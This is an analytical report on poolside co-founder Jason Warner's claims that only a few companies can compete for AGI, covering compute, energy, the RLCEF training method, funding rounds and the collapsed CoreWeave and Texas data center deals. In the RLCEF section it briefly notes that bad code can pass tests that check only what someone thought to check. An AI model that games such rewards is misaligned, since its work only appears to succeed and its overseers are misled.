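# Jason Warner on the AGI race, compute and how few companies can compete

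## Who Jason Warner is and how many companies he thinks can compete

Jason Warner is a software executive and former venture capitalist. In 2023 he co-founded poolside, which trains AI models to write software. Since 2024 he has argued that only a handful of companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that energy and computing hardware determine which ones. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

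The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that train them. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The relevant ones here are Nvidia's H100, followed by the H200 and then the GB300. To train a single large model, a company connects thousands of GPUs into a cluster.

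### Warner and poolside

Warner came to AI through tools for programmers. He grew up in Connecticut, learned to program at about 17 in a student job at an IBM office, and studied computer science at Penn State, as he told Dare to Disrupt, a podcast about the university's alumni, in August 2024. His early career included a video-streaming startup that failed, a year at a division of Enron and a period running engineering at an anti-fraud company. He then worked at Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, and at Heroku, a cloud service for running applications. In 2017 he joined GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, as chief technology officer. He ran nearly everything there except finance and sales, stayed on after Microsoft bought the company, and oversaw the early work on Copilot, its AI coding assistant.

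He then became a managing director at the venture capital firm Redpoint. *Jason Warner*, a biography from Bridgewater, the hedge fund whose operating board he joined in January 2024, dates his time at Redpoint from 2020 to 2022. A 2021 start seems more likely, because Newcomer's 2023 article *Former GitHub CTO Jason Warner Raises $26 Million* says he joined two years earlier, and Warner said in August 2024 that he had been out of GitHub for three years.

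His co-founder at poolside is Eiso Kant, a serial entrepreneur. In *AGI*, Warner and Kant (2025) told a conference of AI engineers that Warner tried to buy Kant's company in 2017, when it already had a working program for completing code, and that Kant kept saying no. Poolside trains its own models from scratch, partly by having a model write code, running the code and letting the model learn from the result. In 2023, the year poolside moved its headquarters to Paris, the founders already saw software as a starting point for models that would remake other industries, according to French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*. Konrad (2025), in *'Alien Intelligence'*, lists customers in defense, financial services, industrial manufacturing, software and the public sector, though the founders would not give him names or sales figures.

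Poolside's name comes from a conversation about compute. Warner told Dare to Disrupt that, before taking any investment, the founders were considering an OpenAI-style arrangement, a 49/51 split in which a smaller cloud company would fund their computing. The cloud company's executives didn't want their own AI team to overhear, so they suggested talking by the pool.

Warner's title has changed since then, and as of August 2026 he is best described as co-founder and co-chief executive. In May 2025 Chain of Thought's *First Code, Then AGI*, a podcast episode with both founders, billed Warner as chief executive and Kant as chief technology officer. By September, when the software company Atlassian announced that Warner would join its board, he was "co-Chief Executive Officer", and The MAD Podcast's *Intelligence Isn’t Enough* (2025) gave Kant the same title in November. A July 2026 report also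 called Warner co-CEO, but in August TNW's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026) called Kant simply chief executive. That is probably shorthand for a shared title, since TNW also reported that the founders were staying, and Gear Live named both men as remaining at poolside after Nvidia licensed its software that month.

### His counts of competitors, 2023 to 2025

Warner's earliest statement about competitors came with poolside's first fundraising in 2023. "The only competitor we think about is OpenAI," he told Newcomer, describing the goal as "narrow AGI through software and code". He seems to have been naming the company poolside measured itself against, not saying that only two companies could compete. The rest of the interview supports this reading. Warner called GitHub Copilot an "interface" and what he was building a "subsystem", so in his view Copilot and Ghostwriter,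 the coding assistant of the startup Replit, could become poolside's customers, although most people would have called them its rivals.

In the summer of 2024, Ryan Newman, the host of Dare to Disrupt, asked Warner how far shortages of chips and energy were shaping the business. Warner answered that poolside had "just closed" a funding round that put it among "less than 15 companies in the world" with clusters of more than 10,000 H100 or H200 GPUs. "There's only four startups in the world with clusters that large," he said, then added, "I think five, maybe."

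This is the most concrete of his counts, since one could in principle check who has the GPUs. But a company can own 10,000 GPUs without working on AGI, because it can rent them all out or use them to pick advertisements. Warner also apparently counted poolside's cluster before the company had switched it on. Weeks later, Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the deal, that poolside was still in talks over the money, though the investors may already have agreed terms and been finishing the paperwork. Konrad dates poolside's cluster of 10,000-plus GPUs to that fall.

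In October 2024, Warner stated that "only a handful of companies will reach AGI" and that "they are being forged at this very moment". Inovia's *Jason Warner*, a page from one of poolside's investors, quotes him, as does AIM Research's profile of the company, *Poolside’s $3 Billion AGI Dream Could Redefine How Software Is Built*. The statement appears to come from the announcement of poolside's second big funding round, because Data Phoenix's report on that round quotes the sentence that follows it. In that sentence, Warner predicts that software development will be the first broad capability where AI overtakes people. He is counting the companies that will reach AGI. He gives no number beyond "handful", no names and no date, and "being forged" leaves some room for a company still taking shape.

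In March 2025 Warner told the HumanX conference in Las Vegas that most companies hoping to build a foundation model, a large general model on which other products run, should build applications instead. According to *Poolside CEO says most companies shouldn’t build foundation models*, a TechCrunch report reprinted in EMEA Tribune, he said founders should leave foundation models alone unless they think intelligence is the most important commodity in the world, on a par with electricity. Those who want one as a "nice to have" for raising venture capital should build a wrapper, a product on top of somebody else's model. He was nearly as critical of companies with only a model to sell, and said the model had to be one part of a product. He also said a company pursuing AGI should take on the most difficult customers, which was his explanation for poolside's work in defense and government.

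Warner hardly mentions chips in the reported HumanX remarks, which is odd given his Dare to Disrupt answer seven months earlier. A founder with total conviction but no cluster would meet the HumanX standard but not the earlier one. Presumably Warner thinks a serious company needs both conviction and a cluster. His advice also happens to suit poolside, since a company that gives up on training its own model has to get one from somebody.

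Two months later he gave a date, which his October forecast had lacked. Pringle (2025), in *Every young worker can have an 'infinitely patient, senior' leader*, reported from the Brainstorm AI conference in London that Warner thought AGI could arrive within three years, so by about May 2028. He defined it as the point "when an AI can basically do the equivalent information work for a person". The definition covers a language model "plus some systems" around it. If that surrounding software helps a model to qualify, then a company that rents a model and builds very good software on it might also reach AGI, and the number of companies that can compete would be larger. Warner could reply that such a company still depends on whoever trained the model, but that is a claim about who holds the power, which is somewhat different from the claim that only a few companies will reach AGI.

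In June 2025 Warner estimated that about 16 companies had a shot at AGI. That month he and Kant argued that the players in the race were "pretty much set", in Konrad's paraphrase. Kant added that "it only takes one breakthrough to turn the tables on everyone".

Those last two claims are in tension. If a single idea can change the ranking, it isn't obvious why that idea couldn't come from an unknown company. The claims are consistent only if a breakthrough is worth little without a large cluster to exploit it on, so that newcomers can't enter the race but the companies already in it can still change places. A company in poolside's position needs both to be true. Konrad thought poolside seemed likely to face long odds of leaping to the front.

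Warner gave his last figure in passing. At the engineers' conference in late 2025, he said that poolside's next generation of models would be open to everybody early the following year, both directly and through Amazon's cloud. He named companies that might build on them, including the coding startups Cursor and Replit and the legal AI company Harvey, and promised them "a fifth model out there that's gonna be at that level". This implies that four companies already sold a model at that level, though he didn't say which four.

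In the same talk, Kant said that most companies doing their own further training used the best open models, which anyone can download, and the examples he gave were Chinese. So Warner and Kant knew of several capable model makers beyond Warner's four, and his count holds only if "that level" means only the top commercial models.

The remark also shows a change in what poolside was competing for. In 2024 Warner told Dare to Disrupt that OpenAI and Anthropic made general-purpose AI while poolside worked in a single domain, software, which he considered the more important of the two. A company that offers its model to Harvey for legal work is competing with OpenAI and Anthropic in general-purpose AI.

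### Whether the counts agree

In date order, Warner's figures are one rival, fewer than 15 companies, a handful, about 16, and four. These differences don't show that he kept changing his mind, because he was counting something else nearly every time. Fewer than 15 companies had a very large cluster, about 16 had a chance at AGI, a handful would actually get there in his view, and four sold a model at the level he was aiming for. It is consistent to think that 16 companies have a chance and only a handful will succeed. Even if he was counting the same thing when he said fewer than 15 in August 2024 and about 16 in June 2025, a few more companies could easily have passed the 10,000-GPU mark in those ten months.

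Warner's one real change was in how open he thought the field was. In October 2024 he thought the winners were still "being forged", and eight months later he thought the line-up was more or less settled. His numbers aren't plainly inconsistent, but they don't show a steadily shrinking field either, because he counted something different each time. Since the numbers can't be compared with each other, the way to test his view is to look at what happened to the companies.

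From 2023 to 2025, Warner consistently counted poolside among the companies that could compete. In 2023 it was OpenAI's challenger, in 2024 "one of those companies" with a large cluster, and in 2025 the maker of the fifth model. The 2024 threshold is the most striking because he set it at 10,000 GPUs, the number AIM Research gives for the cluster poolside had recently activated. A threshold of 30,000 would have shortened the list and excluded poolside. The company stepped back from this position only in August 2026, when, as TNW reports, it explained in a letter to investors why it had stopped building frontier models.

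Several of the statements also coincide with fundraising. The OpenAI remark accompanied the seed round, the cluster count came with the round Warner described as just closed, and the "handful" forecast came with the announcement of that same round. The promise of a fifth model dates from around the time when, the company later said, it had six weeks to find $2 billion for its next cluster. The remarks of March and June 2025 match this pattern less closely. An investor who believes that few companies can reach AGI, and that poolside is one of them, has a strong reason to pay a high price for a share of it, so Warner had a strong incentive to keep the number small.

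That is a reason to be cautious about his figures, but a weaker reason to doubt that he believes them. If he remembers the poolside conversation correctly, he was worrying about who would pay for compute before he had any investors to impress. In the 2024 interview, he also called the need for such clusters "an unfortunate reality of the type of business that we've chosen", which he would be unlikely to say if he were promoting it as an advantage.

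## Why Warner thinks energy and compute decide who stays in

Warner's case for a small field is spread over several interviews from 2024 and a post that he and Kant published in October 2025. Put together, it has five steps:

1. OpenAI showed that models become more capable with more data and compute.
2. Every frontier company therefore has to keep getting larger clusters.
3. Over the next decade, only energy, chips and the AI models themselves will matter much.
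4. Few companies can pay for this, so few will stay in.
5. A company that rents its computing depends on its landlord, so in time it has to build its own data centers.

The first two steps hold up well. The last is the weakest, because the companies with the best models mostly rent.

### Scaling laws and the treadmill

Warner credits OpenAI with the first step. In 2024 he told AI Native Dev, a podcast about programming with AI, that academics and others in the industry had suspected larger models would keep improving, and that OpenAI "had the guts to go do it" and spend the money.

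Researchers call the pattern a scaling law. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its prediction error falls in a regular way as the model gets bigger and trains on more data with more compute. Multiplying the compute by a fixed factor removes a fixed share of the error that training can still remove. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that a tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of it:

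| Compute | Remaining error | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 | 64 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 51.2 | 12.8 |

The error is 100 × C^(−0.097), where C is the compute. The first improvement takes 9 extra units of compute and the third takes 900, yet the third is smaller. A rival with a tenth of the compute is only one row behind, which is a smaller disadvantage than it sounds, but it needs ten times as much compute to move down that row. A small drop in error can also matter a lot in practice if it lets a model finish a programming task it would otherwise fail.

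Companies have kept paying for those rows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has climbed in roughly equal yearly steps, as one would expect if each step needs a multiple of the compute. Better methods explain part of the climb, though. The index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason before answering came out, against 6 points a year for models without that training.

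Warner calls the result a treadmill. He told Dare to Disrupt in August 2024 that OpenAI's proof that scale matters was both a blessing and a curse, because everybody now knew it. A company on this treadmill can grow quickly and still fall behind. Poolside had roughly 10,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the time and about 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Poolside's total at the end of 2024 was therefore something like a fortieth of OpenAI's, though the gap in training compute may have been different because OpenAI needs much of its compute to serve customers.

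Warner thought poolside had to keep scaling up its models even though it specialized in software. He told AI Native Dev that if compute, energy and data were unlimited, everyone would pursue AGI by building a general-purpose model. Because they are limited, he thought a company could get more out of them by concentrating on one field, and poolside didn't mind if its model forgot some butterfly anatomy as a result. But focus is decisive only between models of similar strength. Warner said he would be "dead wrong" to claim that focus was all that mattered, since a specialized model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would have almost no chance against GPT-5, which had not yet been released.

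### How RLCEF works and what it was supposed to add

Poolside's hope of doing better than its cluster size suggested rested on reinforcement learning from code execution feedback (RLCEF). The method is a loop:

1. The system picks a real code base and sets a task in it, such as repairing a function that fails a test.
2. The model writes a solution, or several different ones.
3. A sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the software's normal environment, compiles and runs the code and then runs the tests.
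4. The system turns the results into a reward. In the simplest version, code that passes every test gets 1 and all other code gets 0.
5. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the kind of code that earned a reward, and the loop starts again.

If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, training pushes it toward those two. If all eight fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives it nothing to learn from, so the tasks have to be hard but not too hard.

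In December 2024 Warner told theCUBE (2024), a technology interview show, that poolside was running about 250,000 real code bases this way and generating tens of millions of tasks. He said poolside had modeled the method on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that became better at Go than any human. The comparison is a bit generous, because a game of Go always has a winner, while bad code can pass software tests that only check what somebody thought to check. Warner partly concedes this when he says that software is "almost fully" deterministic but that human taste comes into it.

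Warner saw data as the advantage for a smaller company. Every frontier company, he told theCUBE, already had the same internet text and open-source code. A company that could make its own training data wouldn't have to compete for the rest, and it could promise banks and governments that it didn't need their data. He told AI Native Dev that nearly half of poolside's team worked on making training data, and he thought only a company that cared about software above all would make that effort.

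He was wrong about that last part, or at least not right for long. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) described a way to train models on the results of running the code they write. By July 2026, Meta had published *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), which called rewarding programs that pass hidden tests "now established". The method still takes some skill, since the same paper reports that simply adding speed to the reward tends to fail, partly because timing measurements are noisy. But poolside no longer had the basic idea to itself. Kant admitted as much when he and Warner spoke to AI engineers in late 2025, saying that combining reinforcement learning with language models had felt contrarian in the company's first 18 months but no longer did.

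RLCEF also uses a lot of compute, since the model has to write every attempt and a machine has to run it. *Poolside's journey to AGI*, an essay by Wang, Zinov and colleagues that Warner and Kant co-signed, says that more compute means more experiments and faster learning. A richer company with the same method can therefore run more attempts. In August 2024, Warner said Poolside was on "the same treadmill" as everyone else and claimed only that the technique would give it "some advantage".

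Poolside had one way to get more out of its chips. Warner told theCUBE that its code-completion model did not use the transformer, the standard design for language models. In a transformer, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of relating its parts to each other, but in poolside's design that work only doubled. He planned to use the same design for the next generation of models, which would have reduced the compute needed for each attempt.

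### Why data and talent are missing from the list

Warner told theCUBE that over the next ten years, the digital world would depend on access to electricity and chips, and on the AI models that run on those chips. He said the rest could be "rounding errors".

Warner's omission of data is odd, because in the same interview he called the frontier companies "compute hungry and data hungry". RLCEF probably explains it, because if a company can turn compute into data, data is no longer a separate limit. That works best where a computer can check the answer, and it is much less clear how to do it for legal advice or a negotiation.

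Warner's argument also leaves out skilled people. Konrad noted in June 2025 that Meta was spending billions on AI talent. A company needs compute to compete, but compute alone doesn't put it in front. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total, though Meta used a good part of it to choose which posts and advertisements to show. In May 2026, Meta was still trying to catch up with OpenAI.

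The case for energy is stronger, and has grown since 2024. OpenAI's data centers used 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, they become about 25 times larger in that time, so a company has to start securing power well before it needs it.

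### Who can pay, and whether better methods change the answer

By December 2024 Warner thought the list of players was "largely probably set already", because few had raised enough money. Spending since then supports his view. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Poolside had raised $626 million in total by June 2025, enough to cover about six days of Anthropic's spending at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

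Companies rely on outside financing for sums this large. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing chips and data centers that Anthropic will lease. Anthropic announced the program when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Lenders were willing partly because Google and the chip company Broadcom promised to cover some of the losses if payments stopped. Both companies profit when Anthropic uses more of their hardware. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth at the frontier.

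This changes Warner's fourth step more than it refutes it. Staying in the race depends on whether a company can borrow against its future prospects. That is easier with fast-growing revenue and a giant supplier as guarantor, but few companies have both.

Better methods are a more serious problem for his argument, since they keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. Epoch AI treats such a gain as a multiplier on compute. If a new method is three times as efficient, a company can reach the old result with a third of the compute, or use all of its compute to get a result that would previously have taken three times as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, all of which put the gain at about three or four times a year.

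If a method spreads, rich and poor companies both get the multiplier, and a company with a fortieth of the leader's compute still has a fortieth. The gap could even widen if the best methods helped only on huge clusters, a possibility Epoch AI has tested. But at least one important method, layer normalization, sped up training even on the small networks of 2016 and is still in common use.

Efficiency does change how long the poorer company has to wait. If efficiency triples each year, the company could match the leader's present model in a little over three years without buying another chip. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a far higher estimate of yearly efficiency gains for reaching a level that someone else has already reached. At that rate, the wait would be about eleven months.

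Whether this hurts Warner's argument depends on how AGI is defined. His definition sets a fixed level, so latecomers should reach it too, and compute mostly determines who gets there first. His forecast that only a handful will reach it needs a further assumption, for instance that the first companies there use their AI to pull away from everyone else. He doesn't argue for that in these interviews. Poolside's later Laguna models are some evidence of how far a smaller company can get.

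Kant made his remark about a single breakthrough while the founders were telling Konrad that they had the largest code execution environment in the world. To match OpenAI's total compute of late 2024, poolside would have needed a breakthrough that made its own compute about forty times as effective. It would also have had to keep the breakthrough secret, because OpenAI could have applied the same idea to forty times as many chips. This is compatible with Warner's claim that few can afford to compete, but it fits less well with the treadmill, because if one idea can make that much difference, the size of the cluster doesn't settle who leads.

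### Renting or owning

In August 2024 Warner stated the fifth step mildly. He said Poolside was getting its GPUs through partnerships with cloud companies and would have to build data centers in the future, perhaps starting with its own machines in somebody else's building. By October 2025 he and Kant were much blunter. "If you don't control your infrastructure, you don't control your destiny," they wrote in a post quoted in Data Center Frontier's *How CoreWeave and Poolside Are Teaming Up in West Texas* (2025). They said a company without that control had no chance of competing at the frontier.

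Power shortages were "limiting every lab competing for the frontier", they wrote in a part of the post quoted by the American Public Power Association, a utilities group. They wanted to own the site because it would give poolside long-term control over power, cost and scale. Getting capacity soon had also become as important as getting a lot of it, and a tenant has to wait for the landlord. Kant also wanted to avoid giving up profit to a landlord. The description of his November 2025 interview on The MAD Podcast mentions bringing capacity online "without renting away margin". He described the goal as being "vertically integrated from dirt to intelligence", meaning that one company would own everything from the land to the model.

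However, owning data centers was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for leading. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI "predominantly rent" their compute, and their models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of its capability index that November. xAI, now part of SpaceX, owned its main data centers but probably had less than half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 it rented one of them, Colossus 1, to Anthropic.

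Renting even has some advantages. Warner told theCUBE that poolside, as an Amazon cloud partner, had early access to Amazon's Trainium2 chip, which gave about 40% more performance for the money than the first version. Building makes the fourth step harder, because a company that struggles to pay for GPUs must also finance a power supply. Poolside planned to rent more than 40,000 GPUs from the cloud company CoreWeave while it built the Texas campus.

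Warner and Kant still had a point about dependence. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the terms of Anthropic's deal from SpaceX's stock-market filing. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can accept that risk more easily than most companies because it also rents from Amazon and Google, and any provider would hate to lose it as a customer. A small company with one big cluster has neither protection. So the fifth step is wrong as a general rule for frontier companies, but it was a reasonable worry for poolside.

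### How far Warner treats the race as a safety matter

Warner mostly discusses the race as a question of cost and access. "The Terminator scenario with AI is not a real one," he told Dare to Disrupt in 2024, without saying why. He did consider manipulation by AI-driven bots real, and thought it already produced much of the hostility on Twitter without most readers noticing. He also expected many jobs to change dramatically. At the late-2025 talk he raised a practical safety concern, calling for tight limits on what AI agents may do in sensitive government and defense systems. But in the essay he signed with Wang and colleagues, he looks forward to a model whose reasoning "surpasses our own", so he should explain why he rules out a loss of control.

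## The funding rounds and the Texas data center

Between 2023 and 2025, poolside asked investors for $126 million, then $500 million, then $2 billion, each sum about four times the one before. It got the first two. The third was supposed to pay for a cluster to train frontier models, and poolside lost the cluster when the money didn't arrive in time. It also lost CoreWeave as the first tenant of its planned data center in Texas.

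### The rounds that closed

Redpoint, the venture capital firm Warner had worked for, led the $26 million seed round in 2023, and a second firm, Felicis, led a further investment of $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *Poolside raises $500M to take on GitHub and others* (2024) calls the $100 million a Series A, the usual name for the first large round after the seed, while French Tech Journal describes the same money as a single seed round of $126 million. This funding wasn't enough to put poolside on Warner's later list of companies with very large clusters, because the company got its 10,000 GPUs only with the next round.

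That round, a $500 million Series B led by Bain Capital Ventures, came in October 2024. It valued poolside at $3 billion and brought the total raised to $626 million. Nvidia, eBay and the venture arms of Citi and HSBC also invested. Poolside said it had already spent some of the money on 10,000 Nvidia GPUs to train its next models. Kant said the round made poolside "an entrant into the race". That seems about right for a company with roughly a fortieth of OpenAI's compute.

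### One round, two valuations

A year later poolside was trying to raise $2 billion, more than three times what it had already raised. The Million Dollar Way's *Horizon In The Permian* (2025), a blog post that reproduces a Wall Street Journal report, puts the valuation at $14 billion, while Dataconomy, summarizing Bloomberg, puts it at $12 billion.

Both figures almost certainly describe the same deal. A pre-money valuation is what investors judge a company to be worth before they invest, and the post-money valuation adds their investment. Here, $12 billion plus the $2 billion of new investment makes $14 billion, so the new investors would have owned a seventh of the company.

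According to Dataconomy, Nvidia planned to invest $500 million at first, and up to $1 billion in total if poolside raised the rest. Poolside already had commitments of more than $1 billion, about $700 million of it from existing investors. If those commitments included Nvidia's first $500 million, other investors needed to add at most about $500 million, and Nvidia's second $500 million would have completed the round. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since the money was to pay for the use of its chips.

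In an August 2026 letter to investors, the founders said the $2 billion was for a cluster of 40,000 GB300s. That is $50,000 per GPU, the same as the whole Series B divided by poolside's first 10,000 GPUs. The comparison is rough, because part of the Series B went on research and sales, and poolside was going to rent the GB300s for an undisclosed period. Still, it suggests that staying in the race had become more expensive mainly because the clusters had grown.

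### What poolside announced in October 2025

On October 15, 2025, poolside and CoreWeave announced two deals. In the first, CoreWeave would rent poolside a cluster of more than 40,000 GB300 GPUs, starting in December. In the second, poolside would build a 2-gigawatt campus in West Texas called Project Horizon, with CoreWeave as its anchor tenant. An anchor tenant is the first large customer, and its long lease helps the developer borrow money.

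The 40,000-GPU cluster and the Horizon campus are separate projects, though reports often treat them as one. Data Center Frontier, for instance, introduced Horizon as a 2-gigawatt campus "driven by 40,000 NVIDIA GPUs". CoreWeave (2025) used the word "separately" to distinguish them in its press release. Horizon was also still undeveloped land in October, so the cluster, which was due in December, had to be somewhere else.

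| | Rented cluster | First phase of Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Poolside's role | Customer | Developer and landlord |
| CoreWeave's role | Supplier | Tenant and operator |
| Size | More than 40,000 GPUs | 250 megawatts |
| Planned start | December 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Length of agreement | Not public | 15 years |

In its release, CoreWeave wrote that it "will provide" the cluster but only that it "plans to" serve as anchor tenant. Warner and Kant sounded more certain in their joint post, quoted by the American Public Power Association, where they wrote that the agreement "secures both our immediate and long-term compute needs".

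### How Horizon was supposed to work

The site is 568 acres on Longfellow Ranch in Pecos County, more than 25 miles from Fort Stockton. The ranch belongs to the Mitchell family, oil and gas producers who pioneered hydraulic fracturing. It lies in the Permian Basin, the busiest oil field in the United States, which also produces a lot of natural gas.

Poolside planned to burn that gas on site in aero-derivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines, with a catalytic system to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions. Batteries would even out the load, and a grid connection would serve as backup. One practical reason for this setup, according to The Real Deal's *Nvidia-backed firms plan massive West Texas AI data center*, is that Texas regulators can now cut power to very large users when electricity is short.

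Poolside wanted to save time by having factories make the data halls, with their electrical and cooling equipment, while crews prepared the ground. Builders normally work in sequence, and the computers go in near the end. Trucks would deliver the halls in 2-megawatt units, and each hall could start operating as soon as a crew had connected it. The project would have eight phases of 250 megawatts, or 125 halls in each.

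In an interview that TBPN Digest (2025) summarizes, Kant attributed the hurry to a shortage of data center buildings with power already connected, more than to a shortage of chips or raw energy. He said a company could get 50 megawatts within six to nine months a year earlier, but 250 megawatts now took 18 to 24 months and a 15-year lease worth billions of dollars, which only the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, could sign. He told the Wall Street Journal that "your ability to deliver data centers" mattered, rather than headline gigawatt figures.

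TBPN Digest gives roughly 1,000 GPUs for each 2-megawatt hall. At that ratio, one 250-megawatt phase of Horizon would hold about 125,000 GPUs, and the full campus about a million. CoreWeave described the 250 megawatts as gross power, so the actual counts would probably be somewhat lower, since cooling and other equipment would use some of it. At the same ratio, the rented cluster needed about 80 megawatts, a third of one phase. Horizon at full size would have matched all the data center capacity that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

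The Real Deal reports that a 2-gigawatt build would normally cost about $16 billion without the chips, or $2 billion for each phase if spread evenly. Poolside's modular method might have lowered the figure, but the company was still trying to raise $2 billion for a rented cluster while planning a first phase that could cost another $2 billion. Money spent on the cluster couldn't also pay for the campus, so the campus depended on outside funding, and lenders would want to see a reliable tenant.

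CoreWeave's lease was therefore essential, but it also weakened the claim that Horizon would make poolside independent. *Compute, power, intelligence*, an article from Air Street Press, whose parent firm had invested in poolside, said Horizon gave the company "direct control over the two scarcest resources in AI: power and compute". But the same article said CoreWeave would operate the first phase. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Kant said that having CoreWeave as a tenant let poolside choose how much of the computing to keep and how much to release to the market. That may have been the intention, but poolside would have been relying on CoreWeave both for the chips it needed right away and for the lease behind its long-term plan.

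The completion date was unclear. The Wall Street Journal gave the first quarter of 2027, while The Real Deal said the first 250 megawatts would be running in late 2026. The Journal's date presumably also refers to the first phase, since 15 months is too short to build 2 gigawatts of capacity on empty land.

### How the deals fell apart

In April 2026 the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through* reported that the partnership and the funding round had collapsed. Five people familiar with the matter said the partnership began to falter in late 2025, and that the two companies ended their contract after poolside couldn't bring the first cluster of chips online by CoreWeave's deadline. Four people said the funding talks had stalled because poolside struggled to convince investors that it could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic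 and Google.

CoreWeave told the newspaper that the companies had chosen "different paths for their own strategic and timing reasons". It said it was still open to working with poolside, which declined to comment.

The founders' letter came four months later. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* quotes its account of the cluster. The founders wrote that at the end of 2025 they had six weeks to raise $2 billion for GPUs due to start running in January. They didn't raise it in time, and poolside lost the cluster. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* repeats this account, but it relies on the Wall Street Journal's reading of the same letter, so it isn't independent confirmation.

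The Financial Times and the letter both place the break around the end of 2025, and both describe a missed deadline and a $2 billion round that failed to close. CoreWeave's statement fits either account because "timing reasons" is so vague.

In the newspaper's account, poolside failed to get a cluster running, while in the letter it failed to pay for one. The newspaper's version is a little puzzling if it refers to the rented GPUs, because getting those running was mainly CoreWeave's job. If it refers to Horizon, the deadline can't have been for finished halls, which weren't due for another year, but it could have been for an earlier step such as financing or ordering the turbines. The simplest explanation is that CoreWeave wanted payment or proof of funds by a certain date and poolside couldn't provide it. But the passages TNW quotes from the letter cover only the rented cluster, so the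 newspaper's sources may well have known of a separate problem in Texas.

The accounts also differ on why the round failed. The letter attributes the failure to a lack of time in a race where "capital requirements went vertical", while the Financial Times' sources cite doubts about poolside itself. Both sides have a motive for their explanation, since running out of time reflects better on founders than being turned down, and an investor who declined would want to justify the decision.

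The dates somewhat support the newspaper's account. Poolside was already in the middle of the round on October 15, about eleven weeks before the end of the year, so it had more than six weeks to find the money. The six weeks were more likely the period CoreWeave allowed for payment. Warner and Kant had also said publicly in October that their immediate compute needs were secure, before they had raised the money to pay for them.

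The founders say in the letter that 10,000 to 20,000 of the GB300s would have been enough to build a model that rivaled the frontier. At $50,000 each, 20,000 GPUs come to $1 billion, and poolside reportedly had more than that in commitments. It's unclear why it didn't take half the cluster. CoreWeave may have refused to divide it, since it could easily rent all of it to somebody else. Or the commitments may have depended on poolside completing the whole round, as the second half of Nvidia's did, which would have made them much less useful than cash for a payment due in six weeks.

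Warner's own argument may have made the round harder to close. Poolside's *Chief Electrical Engineer*, an advertisement for a job in Fort Stockton, says that only a small number of companies will achieve AGI and that they "will be given the right to raise large amounts of capital". An investor who accepts that only a few will succeed has to ask whether poolside is one of them. In 2024, when poolside was raising $500 million, enough investors were willing to bet that it was. When it sought $2 billion, they compared it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and according to the Financial Times many weren't convinced. Poolside then faced a circular problem, because the best way to persuade them was to train a frontier model, which required the cluster.

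### Horizon after CoreWeave

After losing the tenant, poolside held talks with Google and other cloud companies, hoping for commitments that would support 400 megawatts of construction. By April, one person familiar with Google's position said those discussions were no longer active. A person familiar with poolside's strategy was more hopeful, telling the Financial Times that Google or another "stronger and better partner" would help buy the chips and finance the power.

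That confidence had some basis, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were all competing for land and electricity. The Financial Times reported that the site could eventually support more than 10 gigawatts, and that poolside planned 2.5 gigawatts of solar and wind power there. The newspaper describes the site as half a million acres, which presumably refers to the whole ranch rather than poolside's 568 acres.

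In January 2026 poolside spun out the data center business as Poolside Infrastructure Company, or PIC. The Financial Times says the aim was to appeal separately to investors in infrastructure and investors in AI models. The split makes financial sense because a power plant with a long lease and a startup training models carry very different risks. But it is hard to reconcile with Kant's statement three months earlier that a frontier company had to be integrated "from dirt to intelligence".

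Cahill (2026), a law firm that represented the lead arrangers, announced in February that PIC had its own $63 million bridge credit facility to buy equipment for a data center. A bridge loan is short-term borrowing that a company expects to replace with larger financing. At the ordinary building costs that The Real Deal reported, $63 million would pay for about 3% of a 250-megawatt phase.

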